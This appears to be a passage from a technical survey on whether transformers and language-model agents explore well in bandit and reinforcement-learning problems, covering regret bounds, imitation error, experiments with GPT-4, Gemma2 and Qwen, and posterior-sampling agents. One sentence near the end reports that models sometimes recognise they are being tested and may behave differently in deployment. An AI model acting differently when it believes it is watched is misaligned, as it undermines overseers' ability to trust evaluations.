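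A limit on exploration is easy to certify for a frozen policy that always takes its highest-rated action, because such a policy doesn't explore at all. But some frozen policies choose at random. One that takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 with probability 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 and departs from its preferred action in 20% of rounds. It explores by both measures, but it learns nothing and loses 0.02 per round forever. Random choices count as exploration only if the system learns from them. If an operator retrains the policy on its own logs every month, the policy and the retraining together form a learning system. A regret bound can cover that system if the retraining follows an analysed algorithm.

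### Transformers that reproduce posterior sampling

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. If its input includes a log of past actions and rewards, its choices can change as the log grows, even though its parameters stay fixed. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a transformer to do this:

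1. Draw a task, such as a bandit problem, from a chosen distribution and generate a log of actions and rewards for it.
2. Train the transformer to predict the task's best action from the log. The developer can look up the best action because the task is simulated.
3. In use, start with an empty log. In each round, draw an action from the predicted probabilities and add the result to the log.

The result is posterior sampling, even though no step rewards exploration. The prediction with the lowest training loss assigns each action its probability of being the best, given the log. The system draws its actions from these probabilities, so it takes each action exactly as often as the matching argument requires. The prior is the distribution of training tasks, so an auditor can inspect it.

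The proof has three conditions. The transformer's predictions must equal the true conditional probabilities for every log. The actions in the training logs may depend only on earlier data in the same log, not on inside knowledge of the task. In an MDP, the transformer must also see the states and actions so far in the current episode, so that it follows one plan until the end. (The version that Lee and colleagues tested in MDPs omits this extra input.)

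Under these conditions, the average regret over n episodes is at most of order C·S√(AH³n), where C is the largest ratio between a task's probability in use and its probability in training. This is the first PSRL bound multiplied by C. Because the equivalence is exact, Goo and Hong's sharper bound also applies when multiplied by C. This is the same C that reached almost 10 million for a harmless-looking wrong prior.

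In a test with five actions and normally distributed rewards, the transformer's regret over 500 rounds matched that of UCB and posterior sampling, even at noise levels absent from training. Lee and colleagues also trained a version on logs that contained extra expert choices, which violates the condition on the training logs. When this version picked an action from a fixed log, it behaved like a pessimistic algorithm that takes the action with the highest lower confidence bound. An auditor therefore needs to know how the developer generated the logs as well as which tasks they came from.

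### Transformers that approximate UCB

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove that transformers can approximate three algorithms, namely LinUCB (a UCB algorithm for linear models), posterior sampling for linear models, and UCBVI. The two UCB algorithms are slightly softened, so that they take the action with the highest index with high probability rather than always. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the transformers for linear models have about √T layers, while the one for UCBVI has 2H + 8.

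Whether training finds such a transformer is a separate question. If the class of transformers contains a perfect imitator, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total reward of the trained transformer differs from that of the algorithm it imitates by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,\ln(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here m is the number of training runs, c is an unspecified constant and 𝒩 measures the size of the class of transformers. The factor ρ measures how much the algorithm that generated the logs differs from the one the transformer is meant to imitate. It equals 1 if the two algorithms are the same and can grow exponentially with T if they differ.

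Because of the factor T², the guarantee requires a very large number of training runs. For LinUCB with d features and A actions, reducing the imitation term to order √T takes about T^6.5·d²A³ runs, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For 200 rounds, five features and ten actions, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ runs. Lin and colleagues trained a much smaller transformer on 100,000 runs, and its regret over 200 rounds was close to LinUCB's.

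The guarantee also covers only the average over the training distribution. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues' transformers did poorly when the reward distribution shifted or when runs were longer than in training, but Lee and colleagues' transformer coped with new noise levels. A developer therefore has to test each model separately against each kind of change.

### How imitation error weakens an inherited bound

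Suppose that, given the same history, an imitator's choice differs from the analysed algorithm's with probability at most η. If both run side by side on the same rewards, the chance that they have made different choices by round t is at most ηt. In the worst case, the imitator loses 1 in every round after the first difference, so

$$\text{extra regret}\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta t\ \approx\ \frac{\eta T^2}{2}.$$

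For T = 1,000 and η = 0.0002, or one different choice in 5,000, the extra regret can reach 100. The information-ratio bound for ten actions over those 1,000 rounds is 107, so adding 100 nearly doubles it. Over 10,000 rounds, η would have to be 0.000002 to keep the extra regret at 100.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, prove a similar result for a broad class of algorithms that includes UCB and posterior sampling. If a transformer's action probabilities stay within a total variation distance of ε from the algorithm's at every possible history, its expected return over H steps differs from the algorithm's by at most BHε, where B is the highest possible return. For a T-round bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is εT², or 200 in the example.

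These bounds assume that one wrong choice can ruin every later choice. A UCB algorithm usually recovers from a wrong choice because it treats the resulting reward as ordinary data. If an imitator also recovers, the extra regret is closer to ηT, or 0.2 in the example, but a certificate could use that figure only with a proof of recovery.

The errors may also fall in the rounds that matter for exploration. In the ten-action example, UCB1 takes action 1 in 97.8% of a million rounds, so a model that always takes action 1 would match 97.8% of the choices in UCB1's log without ever exploring. On the model's own log, UCB1 would choose a different action in every round, because it would pick one of the nine untried actions. An auditor should therefore recompute the algorithm's choices on logs that the imitator produced. About 15,000 such comparisons without a difference would show, with 95% confidence,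 that η is below 0.0002 for histories of that kind.

Wu and colleagues developed a test to use when nobody knows which algorithm a model resembles. They list candidate algorithms, search for histories on which the candidates disagree, and measure how far the model's action probabilities are from each candidate's. The test finds the closest candidate on the list, but that candidate may not describe the model's internal computation.

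In one experiment, transformers could consult costly tools before guessing a hidden answer. A transformer rewarded only for the final result behaved most like an optimal planner, while one rewarded for immediate progress at each step behaved most like a rule that looks only one step ahead. The same difference appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and persisted when the task was reworded. How a model explores can thus depend on a training reward that an auditor of the deployed system may never see.

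Cai and colleagues avoid the factor T² by using the model to predict rewards instead of actions. In each round, their algorithm draws every unobserved reward from the model, then takes the action with the highest average over observed and drawn rewards. An imperfect model adds the KL-based penalty for a wrong prior in every round, so the total penalty grows with T. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the approach to decisions that depend on context, such as information about a user, and proves that the model's errors affect the regret bound only through its prediction loss on offline data. An auditor can measure this loss before deployment, but the KL penalty depends on how far it exceeds the lowest achievable loss, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

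### Bandit experiments on language models

General-purpose language models aren't trained on logs labelled with the best action, so Lee and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them. Researchers have tested them on bandit problems instead. *Can large language models explore in-context?* tested three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, on a problem with five actions, one of which succeeded with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The prompts varied in whether they hinted at the need to explore and whether they summarised past results, among other things. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 over 100 rounds.

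| System | Runs without the best action in the second half | Evenness of choices | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, random output | 40% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, asked for action probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and written reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

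Evenness is five times the share of rounds that go to the least-used action, so 1 means a perfectly even split. Reward is scaled so that 0 means always taking an inferior action and 1 means always taking the best one.

"Random output" means a temperature of 1, where temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Random output reduced failed runs only from 50% to 40%. Asking for probabilities removed these failures but produced the nearly even choices described earlier. Only the last set-up in the table explored well. In a longer test of 200 rounds, it failed in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when the model received the raw history instead of a summary of counts and averages.

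Over 100 rounds, the basic prompt had a higher median reward than posterior sampling because some runs settled on the best action very early. An overseer who compared rewards would have preferred the system that gets stuck. Each GPT-4 set-up had only ten runs, but in a 500-round test more than 60% of basic-prompt runs got stuck, and the prompt's reward fell behind.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in Gemma2, another older family of models. With ten actions and 50 rounds, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only about 65% of the actions when they reasoned in writing, and about 25% when they did not. The researchers then told the largest version to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the indices and act on them. It correctly identified the action with the highest index 87% of the time. In those cases, it still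 took that action only 21% of the time, and took the best action among those it had already tried 58% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) A correct description of UCB in a model's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model's actions follow UCB.

When Schmied and colleagues made the largest model try every action once at the start, it came close to UCB. Giving a smaller version a bonus for untried actions during reinforcement learning on bandit problems raised the share of actions it tried from 50% to 70%. Supervised training on 32,000 runs of UCB produced regret comparable to UCB's.

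*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested newer models with action names that pointed either to the best action or to an inferior one. The table gives normalised regret (lower is better) and the average number of different actions the model tried in nine rounds of an abstract bandit problem.

| Model | Actions available | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Tried, helpful names | Tried, misleading names |
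|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 3 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The action names work like a prior. Posterior sampling with an equally strong and wrong prior would also try few actions in nine rounds, so the results don't show whether the models explore badly or give the names too much weight. Either way, the operator has a system that tries few actions, and renaming an action can change how much it explores. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, which may behave differently.

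Language models can also fail to name a valid action. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to improve exploration without training, lists malformed outputs and parsing errors among the ways language models differ from classical bandit algorithms. A single such error in 5,000 rounds gives the η of 0.0002 from the example.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that a language model that rewrites a program after failed tests approximates posterior sampling, and derives a regret bound from this. The evidence is indirect. The programs stay varied from round to round and the model's choices narrow as test results accumulate, but a mostly greedy model with random output could produce the same pattern. The GPT-4 and Gemma2 results also make it risky to assume that a language model samples from a posterior unless it was trained to.

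Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), so a model may explore more or less in deployment than it did in a test.

### Agents that run posterior sampling explicitly

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) split PSRL into three jobs and give each to a language model, instead of relying on a model to explore by itself. One model keeps a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty, and updates it after each episode. Another reads the summary and writes one plausible version of the environment. A third chooses actions that would be optimal if that version were true.

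The approach handles tasks that have no convenient mathematical model. In the word game Wordle and in a puzzle with 720 possible lock codes, the agent found the answer in fewer attempts than other language-model agents did, although no prompt told it to explore. The results on standard problems were mixed:

- **Five-action bandit:** Over 100 rounds, the agent had lower regret than ordinary posterior sampling when the sampling model's temperature was 1.2. At 1 or below, many runs were close to greedy, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect regret to grow in proportion to time in longer runs.
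- **RiverSwim with three states:** With GPT-4o, regret grew in proportion to time. With o1-mini, a stronger model at the time, the agent matched ordinary PSRL, but planning problems returned when the river was longer.
- **Customer service:** GPT-4o wrote the prior, a list of possible causes with probabilities, and the list sometimes omitted the true cause. The agent did much better when the researchers made sure that the list included it.

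The regret proof doesn't apply to this agent because the matching argument requires draws from the exact posterior. Here the posterior is a piece of text, and a temperature setting affects how varied the draws are. Arumugam and Griffiths note that PSRL keeps a regret bound when the system plans only approximately, and they hope that their agent is similarly robust. That bound allows for errors in planning, which is the third model's job, but not for errors in sampling. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the design as a reusable template and concludes that it retains PSRL's efficient exploration. That conclusion is too strong, because the agent failed on a longer river.

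The proof can apply if ordinary software does the sampling. In a bandit problem with rewards of 0 or 1, a short program can update the Beta distributions exactly and draw from them. The language model can then carry out the chosen action. An auditor can check the draws as they would for any other bandit algorithm.

*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (2026) describes such a sampler, called FABLE, which learns a user's preferences from feedback. The surrounding system removes every prohibited action from the choices before each draw, because an optimistic draw could outweigh even a high penalty. FABLE's regret bound compares it with the best permitted action and requires the draws to have a particular width. The ban on prohibited actions does not depend on this bound, but it does require the surrounding system to identify those actions correctly.

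In these designs, the language model is part of the environment that the sampler learns about. If the provider updates the model, the average reward of each action may change, making old data misleading. *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) uses posterior sampling or LinUCB to control a language-model agent and includes a forgetting factor γ, which reduces the weight of old data at every update. With γ = 0.99, the data on each action never count for more than about 100 observations. This helps the system adapt to changes, but the confidence intervals stop shrinking. The sum of their widths therefore grows in proportion to T, and the standard proof no longer gives a regret bound of order √T.
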